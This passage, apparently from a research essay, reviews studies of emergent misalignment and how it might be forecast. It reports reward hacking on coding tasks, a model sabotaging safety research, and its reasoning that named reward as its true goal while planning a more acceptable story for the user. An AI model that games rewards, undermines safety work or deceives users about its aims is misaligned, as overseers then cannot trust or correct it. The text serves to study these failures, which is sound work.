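Human judgement was a better guide to the control experiments. In one, Betley and Evans's team kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it, for example to use in a computer security class, and most of the misalignment disappeared. People would also think badly of someone who hides a flaw in a beginner's program, but not of someone who gives a teacher a flawed example.

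Anthropic's November 2025 paper "Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL" found a similar effect under more realistic conditions. As Evans described the study to 80,000 Hours, researchers trained a Claude model on programming tasks using something close to the company's usual reinforcement learning. Some tasks had loopholes that let the model score well without doing all the work. As it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to the tasks. When the researchers used it to help with safety research, it sometimes tried to sabotage the work. In some of its written reasoning, it described reward as its real goal and then planned to tell the user something more acceptable.

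The researchers expected the cheating because they had included the loopholes deliberately. The wider misbehaviour was also less surprising than it would have been a year earlier, since they were following up Betley's result. When they changed the instructions to present exploiting the loopholes as acceptable, the model still cheated, but much less of the other misbehaviour followed. The score rewarded the same actions in both cases, so a forecaster could not have predicted from the score alone how the model would behave elsewhere.

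This complicates Yudkowsky's advice to start from the selection criterion. The criterion and some knowledge of beetle biology were enough to predict the beetles' behavior, but a forecaster studying a language model also needs to know what the rewarded action means in the text the model learned from. Human readers are well placed to judge that.

The method has limits that a human reader might not expect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites a study in which the same sort of instruction made two of six models more willing to carry out explicit requests for the behaviour it was meant to prevent. It also cites a study that tested three measures developers use against emergent misalignment. The measures reduced misbehaviour, but some remained and appeared only in response to particular cues, including harmless prompts.

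Anthropic also missed a case in its own models. Some of its internal models answer harmful requests without refusing, so that the company can measure what its systems could do without safeguards. Evans told 80,000 Hours that these models turned out to be somewhat misaligned, which the company had neither intended nor realised. By then, emergent misalignment was well known, and Anthropic had studied this kind of failure closely. Training a model to assist with crimes is an obvious candidate for causing it.

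### Forecasts made from the model itself

Researchers have begun to predict where emergent misalignment will appear by examining a model before they fine-tune it. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recorded the original model's internal activity on each of 822 test questions and compared it with the average activity on the training examples. After fine-tuning, the model tended to give more harmful answers to questions whose activity had been closer to that average. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and training data, where −1 is a perfect relationship and 0 is none. Before fine-tuning, it was −0.07. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that activity recorded before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned a model's answers would be afterwards.

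Li and colleagues' figure probably overstates how well their method would forecast bad answers. They averaged the scores of up to 20 questions at a time, which smooths out individual surprises, and they reported the correlation from the network layer where it was highest. In three of the four sets of training data, questions that allowed freer answers also tended to be closer to the training examples, so distance was not the only thing that varied. Someone must also know that the training data are harmful before the method can predict which questions will draw bad answers from a model. The people in Evans's survey faced the earlier problem of realising that there would be bad answers at all.

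Li and colleagues rewrote the same training material in another format, for instance turning bad medical advice into computer code or insecure code into advice. The content stayed the same, but the rate of misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. This is hard to reconcile with the idea of an assistant that turns into a bad person, because a person's malice would not be expected to depend so heavily on format. The researchers also compared the fine-tuned models with models instructed to play an evil character. The instructed models showed no relationship between distance and harmfulness, and the researchers conclude that emergent misalignment is not a change of persona.

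Other researchers still defend the persona explanation, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) calls the cause "contested". It also notes that misbehaviour varies with the training data. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice tend to recommend harmful things. A forecaster who knew only that the model would become "evil" could not predict that difference.

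On present evidence, the human analogy explains why it matters whether the user asked for the insecure code, but not why the format matters so much, so a forecaster needs measurements of the model as well as the analogy.

*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) sets out a stricter test of foresight than Evans's informal survey. The forecaster has to predict whether a given set of training data will make a model choose misaligned answers more often, and knows the exact criteria beforehand. The researchers ask the model 200 multiple-choice questions, 20 times each, before and after fine-tuning. They count the misalignment as real only if the increase is consistent across the questions and larger than the increase from harmless fine-tuning of the same model. This comparison matters because almost any narrow training can make a model's answers a little more erratic. Even when Betley and Evans's team trained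 a model on secure code, 1% or 2% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, so a forecaster who had predicted "some misalignment" could have claimed to be right.
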